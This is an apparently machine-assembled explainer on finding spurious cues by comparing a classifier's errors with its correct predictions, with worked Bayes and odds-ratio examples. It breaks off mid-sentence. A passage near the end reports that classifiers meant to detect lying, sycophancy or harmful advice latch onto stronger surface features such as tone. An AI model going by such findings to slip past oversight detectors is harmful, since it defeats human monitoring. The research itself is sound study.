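# Using a classifier's false negatives and false positives on an audit set to find the spurious cues it relies on

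## What are spurious cues, audit sets, false negatives and false positives?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. It learns from labelled examples, but the labels do not specify which features of an example make them correct. If some other feature accompanies a class often enough, the classifier can use that feature instead and still get most answers right. Researchers call such a feature a spurious cue, and relying on one is also known as shortcut learning or Clever Hans behaviour. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand questions but, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) recounts, was relying on the facial expressions of the people who asked them. One way to find a spurious cue is to study the classifier's mistakes on labelled examples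 kept out of its training.

The standard example is a data set called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other birds count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have an ocean or a lake behind them, and 95% of the landbirds have a forest behind them.

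Suppose a classifier ignored the bird and answered "waterbird" whenever the picture showed water. On new pictures with the same mix of birds and backgrounds, it would score 95% but get every waterbird on land wrong. Trained networks make the same kind of mistake, though usually less often. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, in the ordinary way. It reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

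The average can stay that high because the difficult combinations are rare. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training pictures, or 1.2%. In a test with the same proportions, a classifier could fail on 40% of them and lose less than half a percentage point of overall accuracy. Developers often test in those proportions because they take their test examples from the same collection as the training data. Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that accuracy on such splits stays high and overstates how well the classifier will do elsewhere.

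### What makes a cue spurious

An intrinsic feature of a class is a property that defines membership in the class, such as the shape of a handwritten digit or a bird's body. A spurious cue is correlated with the class in the data but does not define membership. The background of a bird photo can be a spurious cue, since a gull in a bamboo forest is still a waterbird.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues observe that if the purpose were to sort pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. They also distinguish two origins of spurious links. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so that link exists in the world. A link between waterbirds and a photographer's signature might exist only because of where somebody collected the pictures. Both links are spurious if the label is supposed to describe the bird.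 Somebody has to decide what the label is supposed to describe, because no statistic computed on the pictures can establish it.

Other definitions are meant to avoid the decision. Adebayo (2022), in *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, calls a signal spurious when its correlation with the label changes widely from one domain to another. In Adebayo's example, a hospital tag printed on chest X-rays has a correlation of 0.8 with pneumonia at one hospital and 0.0 at a second, where the images have no tags. One can compute this change given data from both hospitals. But the definition would not count a cue as spurious if its correlation with the class were equally strong everywhere, which might be nearly true of water behind waterbirds.

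Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define a spurious correlation as a class paired with an attribute that is not predictive of the class and also appears with other classes. Steinmann and colleagues object that a cue can be spurious even if it always accompanies its class. The objection seems right, and such a cue is difficult for an auditor because the data contain no member of the class without it.

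### The four combinations of class and cue

With one class and one cue, there are four kinds of example. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the counts below for the Waterbirds training set, where the class is "waterbird" and the cue is a water background.

| | Water background (cue present) | Land background (cue absent) |
|---|---|---|
| **Waterbird (member)** | cue-aligned: 1,057 | cue-conflicting: 56 |
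| **Landbird (non-member)** | cue-conflicting: 184 | cue-aligned: 3,498 |

A cue-aligned example is a member of the class with the cue or a non-member without it. In these pictures, the background and the bird indicate the same answer, so a classifier that uses either one will be right. A cue-conflicting example is a member without the cue or a non-member with it, so the background and the bird indicate different answers.

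The literature calls each cell of the table a group. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier serves worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (correct answers in g ÷ examples in g)

Ye and colleagues give the equivalent for training, the largest average loss of any group. Unlike average accuracy, neither quantity depends on how common each group is.

In the Waterbirds test set, half of each class has a water background and half has a land background, so the background-only classifier would score 50% there. Sagawa and colleagues got their 97.3% average by reweighting to match the skewed training proportions. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) reports 82.1% overall and 45.9% on the worst group for a smaller network, a ResNet-18, on test pictures with balanced backgrounds. The 97.3% and 82.1% averages are therefore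 not comparable.

### CelebA and Colored MNIST

Much of this research also uses two other data sets alongside Waterbirds. One of them, CelebA, contains about 200,000 celebrity portraits. The class is blond hair and the cue is gender, as recorded by the data set's annotators. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports that over 94% of the blond training images show women, close to the 95% figure for Waterbirds.

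The resemblance is only partial. *Mind the GAP* reports that the training set has 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men, but 71,629 non-blond women and 66,874 non-blond men. The non-blond class is almost evenly split by gender, so only the blond class is skewed. A classifier that called every woman blond would be wrong about three women in four. Treating a man as evidence against blond hair works much better, since only 2% of the men are blond. A classifier that did this would tend to miss blond men, but they hardly affect its average accuracy. The usual test set has 180 of them among 19,962 portraits, so a classifier could miss every one and still score 99.1%. Vitry and colleagues subsample the training images to raise the correlation between hair and gender to 0.95. Their ordinarily trained network then reaches 95.3% accuracy overall and 43.4% on the worst group.

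Colored MNIST adds colour to MNIST, a collection of grey handwritten digits. It exists in more than one version. Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, introduced it with two classes and two colours, and tied the label more closely to the colour than to the digit. *Fishr* (2021) gives the recipe:

- Digits 0 to 4 form one class and digits 5 to 9 the other, with a 25% chance that a label is flipped.
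- Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one part of the training data and 90% in the other.
- At test time the agreement drops to 10%.

A classifier that identified every shape correctly would score 75% on this version, because the flipped labels would make a quarter of its correct answers look like errors.

Vitry and colleagues use a version that suits an audit better. It keeps all ten digits as separate classes and assigns each its own colour, which appears on that digit with probability 0.95 in training. Researchers can also manipulate this cue easily by recolouring a digit without changing its shape.

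### Correlation in the data and reliance in the model

A particular classifier may or may not use a 95% correlation in a collection of pictures. People often confuse the correlation with the classifier's use of it, partly because the terms vary. Steinmann and colleagues call the link in the data a "spurious correlation" and a model's use of it a "shortcut", whereas *Spawrious* (2023) reserves the word "spurious" for correlated features that the classifier already treats as features of the class.

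A classifier relies on a cue if its output changes when the cue changes and everything relevant to the true label stays the same. The idea follows *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021), which formalises the requirement that changing irrelevant parts of an input should not change the prediction. Reliance comes in degrees. If swapping a lake for a forest lowers a classifier's confidence in "waterbird" from 99% to 70%, the classifier relies on the background even though its answer stays the same.

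A model does not necessarily use a cue that correlates strongly with a label. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, studied MNLI, a data set of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, the word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction, meaning that the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word is present. To test whether models use such cues, they collected ten surface patterns that correlate with a label, had a language model rewrite sentences to remove the pattern and keep the logical relation, and measured how far the probability of the associated label fell. BERT, an older language model, used nine of the ten patterns, and its successor RoBERTa used six. Neither model used a pattern with an odds ratio of 10.01, in which the first sentence contains "always"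 or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no".

The mismatch can also go the other way. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) studied classifiers for facial attributes in CelebA. They altered a face until one classifier's score dropped, then checked whether other classifiers' scores changed with it. The scores for "male" and "big nose" showed little connection, although the two labels are strongly correlated. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" barely correlate in the labels, yet their scores moved together. An edit made by a generative model can change more of a face than intended, which weakens this evidence, but the results do suggest that label correlations are a poor guide to what a classifier uses.

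Sagawa and colleagues trained the same network on the same Waterbirds pictures in two ways, both with strong regularisation (a penalty that keeps a network from fitting its training examples perfectly). Ordinary training gave 95.7% average and 21.3% worst-group accuracy. Group DRO, a method that minimises the loss on the worst-off group, gave 96.6% and 84.6%. The correlation in the training data was identical, and it would be hard to tell from the averages how much the two classifiers differed.

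### What the auditor has to work with

An audit set is a collection of labelled examples, kept out of training, for examining a finished classifier. Vitry and colleagues allow it to come from a validation split, relabelled deployment data or deliberate stress tests. The link between cue and label may differ from the one in the training data, which affects how much the audit set can reveal. This broad definition requires only class labels, but Adebayo reserves the term for a small data set on which an expert has checked every label and marked the important features.

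Vitry and colleagues describe a setting that is common in practice. The auditor has a frozen model, whose parameters stay fixed, and the correct class of each audit example. Some methods also require access to the network's internal activations and gradients. The auditor does not have the training pipeline, so they cannot retrain the model to see what changes. They also have no cue labels. For example, nobody has recorded which birds stand in front of water, and the auditor may not suspect that the background matters. Without these labels, the auditor cannot compute worst-group accuracy. Researchers can report it on the three test beds because their cues are already labeled.

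What remains is a list of predictions next to a list of correct answers. For any class y, the mistakes that involve y fall into two sets:

- FN(y), the false negatives of y: examples whose true class is y and whose predicted class is something else.
- FP(y), the false positives of y: examples whose predicted class is y and whose true class is something else.

With two classes, every false negative for one is a false positive for the other. A waterbird that the classifier labels "landbird" belongs to both FN(waterbird) and FP(landbird). If the bird is pictured in a forest, the image lacks the cue for waterbirds and has the cue for landbirds. An error on such a cue-conflicting example is informative because it is the kind of mistake that reliance on the cue would produce.

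With more than two classes, each mistake is still both a false negative of the true class and a false positive of the predicted class, but the two need not be equally informative. For example, suppose that in ten-class Colored MNIST most 1s are red, most 4s are cyan and most 7s are green. A red 4 that the classifier labels "1" is informative about both classes, because it is a false negative of 4 without the usual colour of 4s and a false positive of 1 with the usual colour of 1s. A green 4 that the classifier labels "1" is still an informative false negative of 4, but it is not an informative false positive of 1, because it isn't red and so the usual colour of 1s cannot explain the label.

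## Why do a classifier's errors carry information about the cue it uses?

Relying on a cue helps a classifier when the cue agrees with the true label and causes some errors when it conflicts. The errors are therefore concentrated among the conflicting examples, so an auditor can infer the cue from what the errors have in common. This inference depends on simple probability and a few assumptions about the examples that can fail.

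### How reliance changes the error rates

A very simple classifier might use both the bird and the background. It gives a picture e points for how much the bird looks like a waterbird, adds w points if there is water, and answers "waterbird" if the total is at least t. If t is 10 and w is 4, the classifier correctly labels a mallard in full view with e = 12 on any background. It correctly labels a gull seen from behind with e = 7 on a lake, where the total is 11, but not in a forest, where the total is 7. It mislabels a blurred heron with e = 3 in both places.

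So the background decides the answer only for birds whose own score lies between t − w and t, here between 6 and 10. On land the classifier misses every waterbird below 10, and on water it misses only those below 6. The difference between the two miss rates is the share of waterbirds inside that band:

miss rate without the cue − miss rate with the cue = share of members with t − w ≤ e < t

Landbirds in the same band produce the extra false positives. The classifier labels a landbird that gets 7 points a "waterbird" on a lake but a landbird in a forest. Relying on the cue therefore raises the miss rate where the cue is absent and the false-positive rate where it is present. Vitry and colleagues illustrate the idea similarly for coloured digits, with the shape of a 1 on one axis, redness on the other and the classifier's boundary running between them.

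The subtraction assumes that waterbirds on land have the same spread of bird scores as waterbirds on water, which is not always true of real photographs. A classifier can also rely on a cue without making any errors because of it. If no bird's score falls inside the band, removing the lake may lower the classifier's confidence but never changes its answer, so its errors won't reveal that it relies on the lake.

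### From error rates to the make-up of the errors

The auditor starts with a list of errors and wants to know how many of the false negatives should lack the cue if the classifier relies on it. Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of an error given the cue into the probability of the cue given an error, supplies the answer. It needs these quantities:

- m₀ and m₁ are the miss rates for members of the class without and with the cue.
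- f₀ and f₁ are the false-positive rates for non-members without and with the cue.
- q is the share of members in the audit set that have the cue, and r is the share of non-members that have it.

Then:

P(no cue | false negative) = m₀(1 − q) ÷ [m₀(1 − q) + m₁q]

P(cue | false positive) = f₁r ÷ [f₁r + f₀(1 − r)]

The formula for false negatives is easier to read as odds:

odds that a false negative lacks the cue = (m₀ ÷ m₁) × ((1 − q) ÷ q)

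The ratio of miss rates reflects the classifier's behaviour, whereas (1 − q) ÷ q depends only on which pictures are in the audit set. If half the members have the cue, (1 − q) ÷ q is 1 and the odds equal the ratio of miss rates. If nearly all members have it, the same classifier's errors are much weaker evidence that it relies on the cue.

### A worked example

Suppose an audit set has 1,000 pictures, 250 for each combination of class and cue, and the classifier gets 40% of the cue-conflicting pictures wrong and 2% of the cue-aligned ones.

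| | Cue present | Cue absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Member** | 245 true positives, 5 false negatives | 150 true positives, 100 false negatives |
| **Non-member** | 100 false positives, 150 true negatives | 5 false positives, 245 true negatives |

Of the 210 errors, 200 are informative. Bayes' rule gives the same proportion for false negatives and false positives: 0.40 × 0.5 ÷ (0.40 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5), or about 95%. The classifier's overall accuracy is 79%, and its worst-group accuracy is 60%. These invented error rates are not extreme, since the Waterbirds network that Vitry and colleagues tested on balanced backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy below 60%.

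An informative error doesn't prove that the cue caused that particular mistake. If the cue made no difference, the classifier would presumably miss 2% of the members without it as well, which is 5 pictures. So the missing cue accounts for about 95 of the 100 false negatives in that cell, but an auditor can't tell from the list which 95. The evidence comes from the number of errors, so three or four errors provide little evidence that the classifier relies on the cue.

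### Why the comparison needs correct predictions of the same true class

In the example, 95% of the false negatives lack the cue, but this alone is little evidence that the classifier relies on it. If 95% of the waterbirds in an audit set stood on land, a classifier that ignored the background would have about 95% of its false negatives on land. The auditor also has to know how often the cue is missing from the waterbird images that the classifier gets right.

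In the worked example, the false negatives consist of 100 members without the cue and 5 with it. The true positives, which are members that the classifier gets right, consist of 150 without and 245 with. The odds ratio compares the two:

(100 ÷ 5) ÷ (150 ÷ 245) ≈ 33

Among members, the odds that the cue is missing are about 33 times as high for false negatives as for true positives. If the classifier ignored the cue, this odds ratio would be near 1, provided that members with and without the cue were equally hard to classify. Among non-members, the odds that the cue is present are also about 33 times as high for false positives (100 with the cue, 5 without) as for true negatives (150 with, 245 without).

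The odds ratio does not depend on how common the cue is in the audit set, whereas the raw share of errors without the cue does. If the auditor doubled the number of waterbirds on water, both the 5 and the 245 would double and the ratio would stay at 33. Small counts in any cell would still make the estimate noisy.

The errors must also be compared with correct predictions from the same true class. Suppose a classifier ignores the background but misclassifies 20% of waterbirds and only 4% of landbirds. The audit set has 500 of each, with 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The classifier makes 120 errors, and 96 of them (80%) have a water background, compared with 46% of its 880 correct predictions. An auditor who compared all errors with all correct predictions would wrongly conclude that water backgrounds cause errors. The difference arises only because waterbirds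 are harder for this classifier and usually appear on water. Among waterbirds alone, 95% of both the errors and the correct predictions have a water background.

Veitch and colleagues prove a general result behind this rule for cases where the true class causes what appears in the input, as a bird's species causes its shape in a photograph. If changing the cue would never change a classifier's output, then its predictions are statistically independent of the cue among examples of the same true class. If error rates within a class differ with the cue, that is therefore evidence that changing the cue would sometimes change the classifier's output.

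The rule changes when the input causes the label. One of their examples is a program that predicts from the text of a product review how many readers will vote it helpful. The text influences the votes, and the cue is whether the review is positive. Book buyers might write more positive reviews and also vote more generously. If there is a common cause like this, and reviews are not selected into the data, the predictions of a classifier that doesn't use the cue are independent of the cue across all reviews. They need not be independent of it among reviews with the same number of votes, so the within-class comparison could wrongly suggest that the classifier uses the cue. This problem affects some text audits but not most image audits.

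A classifier may still rely on a cue even if its predictions are independent of that cue within the class. Veitch and colleagues point out that this independence is necessary but not sufficient to rule out reliance, because it describes averages, which can hide the cue's effect on single inputs. If water helped the classifier recognise gulls but hindered it with herons, the two effects could cancel out in the miss rate.

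### What each kind of error adds

A false negative without the cue shows that the intrinsic features in that picture were not enough for the classifier. A false positive with the cue suggests that the cue was enough without them. An audit may find only one of these. In the points example, if every landbird scored below 6, a water background would never cause the classifier to label one a waterbird. The false positives would then give no evidence that the classifier uses the background, while the false negatives could still include many waterbirds on land. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) recommends that developers of systems built on language models examine both kinds of error. It also separates systematic errors, which share a cause, from random ones, which have no single cause. The 200 informative errors in the worked example are mostly systematic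 in this sense.

An auditor can learn less from an error when there are only two classes, because every error is a false negative for one class and a false positive for the other. If the classifier labels a gull in a forest "landbird", it may rely on water to recognize waterbirds or on trees to recognize landbirds, and the error is the same either way. The ambiguity is smaller for a cue such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, because nothing else takes the tag's place when it is absent.

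Some researchers use false positives to infer what a classifier has wrongly learned. *Probing the Probes* (2025) examines linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept from a network's internal activations. It collects 50 of a probe's false positives, which are examples the probe accepts even though they lack the concept, and trains a second probe on their activations. Since the concept is absent, the second probe should pick up features that merely accompany it. The method depends on the false positives really lacking the concept.

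### Do false negatives contain the intrinsic feature, and do false positives lack it?

Vitry and colleagues state both premises and argue briefly for the first. A false negative, they say, must have the intrinsic attributes of its class, or it would not have the label. But the picture may not show those attributes, even though the bird has them. A gull behind reeds with only a wing showing may have been labelled a waterbird by someone who saw the whole bird. *ImageNet-X* (2022), which catalogues how photographs differ from typical pictures of their class, has separate categories for objects cut off by the frame and objects hidden by something else. If the hidden gull is on land and the classifier misses it, the auditor will count the error as evidence about the cue the classifier uses, though a classifier that looked only at the bird might have missed it too.

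An error can also come from a wrong label. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) lists the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as water birds, although all three are land birds. With labels like these, correctly classifying a meadowlark in a field as a land bird counts as a false negative, even if the classifier doesn't use the cue.

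False positives are harder to interpret when species look alike. If the classifier labels a raven on a beach as a waterbird, the water may have misled it, or it may have mistaken the raven for a cormorant, which is also large and black. Pictures that contain two animals are also ambiguous, since the classifier may have correctly detected a duck in the background.

These cases weaken the argument less than they seem to. In the points example, the cue changes the answer only for birds between 6 and 10 points, which are the half-hidden waterbirds and the landbirds that resemble waterbirds. The classifier recognizes a typical gull in a clear picture without the lake, and it still labels a hummingbird over a lake a landbird because the bird looks too little like a waterbird. Occluded birds and look-alikes should therefore appear among the informative errors of a classifier that relies on the background,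 so finding them does not refute that reliance. An auditor can test for it by checking whether the classifier also mistakes ravens for waterbirds when there is no water in the picture.

In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) checked how false positives differ from correct predictions in a much larger collection, ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. They used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small malicious changes to its inputs. For each class, they took the five units in the network's last internal layer that best predicted that class. Crowd workers looked at pictures that strongly activated each unit and voted on whether it responded to part of the object (a core feature) or to the background or a separate object (a spurious feature). The workers labeled 4,370 pairings of class and unit as core and 630 as spurious.

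For the 324 classes with at least one feature of each type, Singla and colleagues compared the network's false positives with its true positives. In 84 classes, the false positives had higher values on the spurious features and lower values on the core features, as the inference predicts. For example, the network labelled a fireboat an airship, apparently because of a cloudy sky. In 17 classes the reverse was true, and the spurious cue helped the network. For instance, a flame let it recognise a matchstick that lay mostly outside the frame, although a flame is not part of a matchstick. In the other 223 classes, the values on the two types of feature did not shift in opposite directions.

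The 84 classes are 83% of those with a clear pattern but only 26% of all those in the analysis. The test compared false positives with members of the predicted class, which usually show the spurious cue more often than non-members do. Singla and colleagues had also chosen the test pictures for high values on the features of their own class, which widened this difference. Higher spurious values among the false positives are therefore striking. Their lower core values are less so, because the choice of pictures would help to produce them. The analysis supports the premise that false positives tend to lack the intrinsic feature, but with enough exceptions that an auditor should check it for each class.

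### Is the cue a stand-in for difficulty?

The most serious worry is that examples without the cue are harder for some other reason. Suppose a classifier ignores the background but misses half of the waterbirds that foliage partly hides and 2% of those in plain view. Foliage hides 40% of the waterbirds on land but only 5% of those on water. With 250 waterbirds on each background, the classifier misses 53 on land and 11 on water. The odds ratio is about 5.8, entirely because foliage hides more of the birds on land.

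False positives help distinguish reliance on the background from a background that makes birds harder to see. Reliance raises the error rate for waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, while a difficult background raises it for both classes on that background. Foliage that hides waterbirds would hide landbirds as well, so at the same error rates the classifier would also mistake 53 landbirds on land and 11 on water for waterbirds. Only 17% of its false positives would then have the cue, a water background, compared with 95% in the worked example of a classifier that relies on the background.

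Difficult images could produce the full pattern of errors expected from reliance on the background only if birds were harder to recognize on mismatched backgrounds. This can happen in ordinary photographs, where gulls over a forest and songbirds over a lake might appear mostly as distant specks in flight. It is unlikely in Waterbirds, because a bird's pose and visibility have nothing to do with the pasted background. An auditor with ordinary photographs therefore needs further tests, such as edits that change only the background.

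Ravuru and Srivastava provide some evidence on how often the errors mislead. They first screened each text pattern by its false positives. Among training examples whose correct label was not the one associated with the pattern, they tested whether the model gave the associated label more often when the pattern was present. On MNLI, all ten patterns passed this screen for both BERT and RoBERTa. They later rewrote sentences, and by that test the screen was wrong about one of the ten patterns for BERT and four for RoBERTa.

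It did far worse on IMDB, a collection of film reviews that a model sorts into positive and negative. Eight patterns, words such as "excellent" and "stupid", passed the screen for BERT, but the rewriting confirmed none of them. Removing a pattern shifted the predicted probability by 0.67 percentage points on average. Ravuru and Srivastava note that reviewers use such words to express the sentiment that the task is about. A negative review that contains "excellent" probably praises something, and BERT may mistake it for a positive review because of the praise as a whole. The false positives thus had some of the intrinsic feature, and the premise failed. The IMDB result comes from a single training run, and the reviews average 231 tokens (words or pieces of words), so removing a few may change too little to reveal a weak dependence.

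### When training leaves the choice of feature open

In Waterbirds, 5% of the training pictures of each class conflict with the cue, so learning about the birds can somewhat improve the network's training accuracy. A 2026 set of experiments on text classifiers removed the conflicting examples. Each experiment paired two features of a text, such as its language and whether it was code or prose, so that the classifier learned to separate, for example, Spanish code from English prose. Either feature alone would give perfect accuracy on such data, so accuracy on more data of the same kind could not show which one the classifier had learned.

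The test used Spanish prose and English code. If the label is supposed to mean "code" but the classifier has learned to detect Spanish, it will accept the Spanish prose and miss the English code. Its false positives will therefore contain the cue, Spanish, and its false negatives will lack it. The fine-tuned classifier did follow the language.

The researcher chose 37 features with two values each, from capital letters and formal style to sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim). The features combined into 663 usable pairs. The values in each pair could be matched up in two ways, and training on both gave 1,326 contests. One language model wrote most of the passages, and another checked that each had the intended features. Some classifiers were fully fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, and others were linear probes on its activations.

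For each pair of features, the researcher measured how strongly the classifier favored one over the other, in nats (units of natural log-odds), averaged over the two kinds of conflicting text. The results fitted a rule in which each feature has a strength, like a chess player's rating, and the difference between two strengths predicts the margin. With strengths estimated from all the other pairs, the rule correctly predicted which feature the classifier favored for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. The two kinds of conflicting text mostly gave similar margins, with a median gap of 1.3 nats, while a clear win was typically 5 nats or more.

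Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI, all relevant to AI safety, were among the weakest of the 37 features, while language was among the strongest. When lying competed with emotional tone, a classifier put a flat-toned passage in the unemotional class at odds of about 270 to 1, even though every sentence in it was false. A classifier trained on that data to detect lies would miss those told in a neutral tone. Fine-tuning a larger, 27-billion-parameter model strengthened all the safety-relevant features, harmful advice most of all.

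An AI system did most of this work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researcher is about 80% confident in the overall story, but thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, and worries most about how the passages were generated. The strengths of the features also depend on how they are paired. The model learned mood when the classes were confident, happy texts and hedged, sad texts, but learned confidence when the classes were confident, sad texts and hedged, happy texts.

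An auditor also needs the aligned examples to distinguish a classifier that follows a cue from one that gives nearly every input the same answer. The latter happened in about 40% of the fine-tuning runs on pairs of features with similar strength. A classifier that always answers "code" accepts Spanish prose, just as one that follows the language does. But it also accepts English prose, an aligned example that a language-follower would get right, and it makes no mistake on English code. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model followed, so an auditor needs to check each newly trained classifier's errors before applying earlier findings to it.

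## How are error examples with and without a suspected cue selected?

An auditor often begins with a suspicion, for example that a bird classifier uses the water in the picture. To check it, the auditor sorts the audit set by true class and by whether the cue is present, then sees where the errors fall:

1. Write down what counts as the cue and mark every audit item as having it or lacking it, without looking at the classifier's answers.
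2. Separate the items by true class.
3. Within each class, compare the error rate with the cue and without it.
4. Test whether each difference is larger than chance would usually produce.
5. Look through the errors with the cue and the errors without it, next to some correct predictions from the same class.

Suppose 400 of the audit pictures show waterbirds, 380 on water and 20 on land, and the classifier misses 8 on each background. The miss rate is 40% on land and about 2% on water, but an auditor who looked only at the 16 misses would not see this difference, because they are evenly split. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a probability of less than one in a million for a result this uneven if the background made no difference.

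The auditor also has to mark whether the cue is present in the correct predictions, and there may be thousands of them. To save work, the auditor can mark all the errors and only a random sample of the correct predictions. In the earlier worked example, the classifier missed 100 waterbirds without the cue and 5 with it, and correctly labelled 150 without and 245 with. If the auditor marked a random fifth of the correct predictions, they would expect to find about 30 without the cue and 49 with it. The odds ratio, (100 ÷ 5) ÷ (30 ÷ 49), would still be about 33. To recover the miss rates, the auditor counts each sampled correct prediction five times.

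### Ways of marking the cue

People can mark almost any cue, but they need a written rule for borderline cases, such as whether a puddle counts as water. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) had a person and a language model independently decide from job postings whether each job was remote. They agreed on only 67 to 73% of the postings. Most of the disagreements were about definitions, such as whether a job with some days at home counts as remote.

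Annotators should not see the classifier's answers. An annotator who knows that the classifier missed a gull might be quicker to call a muddy shoreline "land". In a study of pay, Farahat found that a person's labels for whether jobs were remote tracked pay about three times as steeply when the person could see the salary as when Farahat hid it. The comparison used 200 postings, so it is only suggestive, and the language model showed no such effect.

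For text, the auditor can write the cue as a short program that returns true or false. Ravuru and Srivastava did this for every pattern they tested. Their rule for negation splits the second sentence at its spaces and checks whether any piece is on a list of 21 words, such as "never", "not" and "don't". A rule like this takes almost no compute and always gives the same result, but it matches text very literally. The negation rule misses "Nothing" with a capital letter and "never" followed by a full stop. Another of their rules, meant to find film reviews that mention a favourite alongside a negation, looks for the letters "no" anywhere in the text, so it counts "know" as a negation. Topics and writing styles are hard to express as rules.

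A language model can mark cues that are hard to define with a simple rule, though it has trouble with some that are easy to define. Ravuru and Srivastava compared three models' marks with exact rules for ten test patterns, on 99 examples each. Qwen3-32B agreed with the rule 99.5% of the time on simple patterns, such as the presence of a keyword, but 84.8% of the time when a pattern combined two conditions or involved a negation. For Gemini Flash Lite, a cheaper model, agreement fell from 97.5% to 58.2%. Newer models may do better, and an auditor can easily test one the same way on a few hundred items.

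Image-text similarity is a common way to mark which pictures contain a cue. A model turns pictures and captions into vectors, placing each picture close to captions that fit it. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) describes the usual way to classify with such a model, which is to write one caption per class, such as "a photo of a dog", and assign each picture to the caption with the most similar vector. To mark the background, an auditor could use the captions "a bird on water" and "a bird on land".

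These models can rely on spurious cues themselves. One that associates ducks with ponds might label a duck in a field as being on water. The scores may also fail to separate the groups. In *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026), the similarity scores of dark-haired men and blond men in CelebA largely overlap. An auditor could have people label the pictures whose two scores are close.

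If the suspected cue is an object, you can search for it with a detector that accepts any object name. *SpurLens* (2025) ranks pictures by such a detector's output. People checked the top 10 and bottom 10 pictures for 45 randomly selected classes, and their judgments of whether the cue was present mostly matched the detector's output. This supports comparing the two ends of the ranking, but the middle probably contains the difficult cases, such as a cue that is small or partly hidden.

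### Ranking pictures by a network's own features

A unit inside a network can also serve as a cue detector. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, used the 630 pairings of an ImageNet class and a network unit that people had labelled spurious, the same ones that Singla and colleagues worked with. They gave each picture a score for how strongly the spurious units of its class respond to it:

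spuriosity of picture x for class c = average, over the spurious units i of c, of (activation of i on x − mean activation of i in c) ÷ (standard deviation of i in c)

Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation puts the units on the same scale. Ranking the pictures within each class by score then places otters in rippling water near the top and otters on land near the bottom. The score has to be specific to the class because a feature can be spurious for one class and intrinsic to another. For example, one unit that responds to flowers is spurious for "monarch butterfly" but not for "daisy".

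Moayeri and colleagues checked the units with heatmaps, which highlight the part of a picture that activates a unit. For 95.3% of the pairings they had labelled, spurious or not, the heatmaps highlighted the same cue across the fifth of the class's pictures with the highest activations. This is stronger evidence for the top of the ranking than for the bottom. A picture with blurred or unusually coloured water might activate the unit only weakly and so be counted as lacking the cue.

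They then compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation pictures in each of the 357 classes with at least one spurious unit. All 89 models they tested did worse on the lowest-ranked pictures, by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points. The gap varied much more between classes than between models, and models tended to have large gaps in the same classes.

The average gap is much stronger evidence than the gap for any one class. Each group has ten pictures per class, so one changed answer moves a class's accuracy in that group by 10 points. Averaging over 89 models does little to remove this noise, because every model was tested on the same 20 pictures per class. The same classes could have large gaps across models partly because a few of their pictures are hard for reasons other than the cue.

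### How marking errors distort the comparison

Some marks will be wrong whichever method the auditor uses. Let a be the share of items marked as having the cue that actually lack it, and b the share of items marked as lacking it that actually have it. If the marking errors have nothing to do with the outcome, then, as Farahat explains:

measured difference = (1 − a − b) × true difference

Suppose a classifier misses 40% of waterbirds on land and 2% of those on water, a difference of 38 percentage points. If a is 10% and b is 20%, the auditor will measure a difference of 26.6 points. A larger audit set would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the 11.4-point shortfall.

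Errors in marking the cue do more harm when they are related to the classifier's errors, because they can then create a difference where none exists. Suppose a classifier doesn't use the background and misses 25 of 250 waterbirds on land and 25 of 250 on water. An image-text model marks the backgrounds, but it was trained on so many pictures of ducks on ponds that it marks 100 of the land pictures as "water". All 100 show the bird clearly, so the classifier gets them right. The auditor now finds 25 misses among 150 pictures marked "land" (17%) and 25 among 350 marked "water" (7%). This difference is statistically significant at the 1% level.

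To catch this, a person can check a sample of the marks that includes items marked with and without the cue, and both errors and correct predictions. If the rate of wrong marks differs greatly between errors and correct predictions, the auditor should fix the marks before comparing error rates.

### A screening test for false positives

Before rewriting any sentences, Ravuru and Srivastava screened their patterns with a statistical test for extra false positives. One pattern, for example, is negation in the second sentence, which is associated with the label "contradiction".

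The test compares two rates:

r₁ = P(model gives the associated label | pattern present, true label is different)

r₀ = P(model gives the associated label | pattern absent, true label is different)

The control examples for r₀ must also have a different true label. Otherwise, the model's correct answers of "contradiction" would raise the control rate and hide the effect. A two-proportion z-test then divides the difference by the amount of variation that chance would produce:

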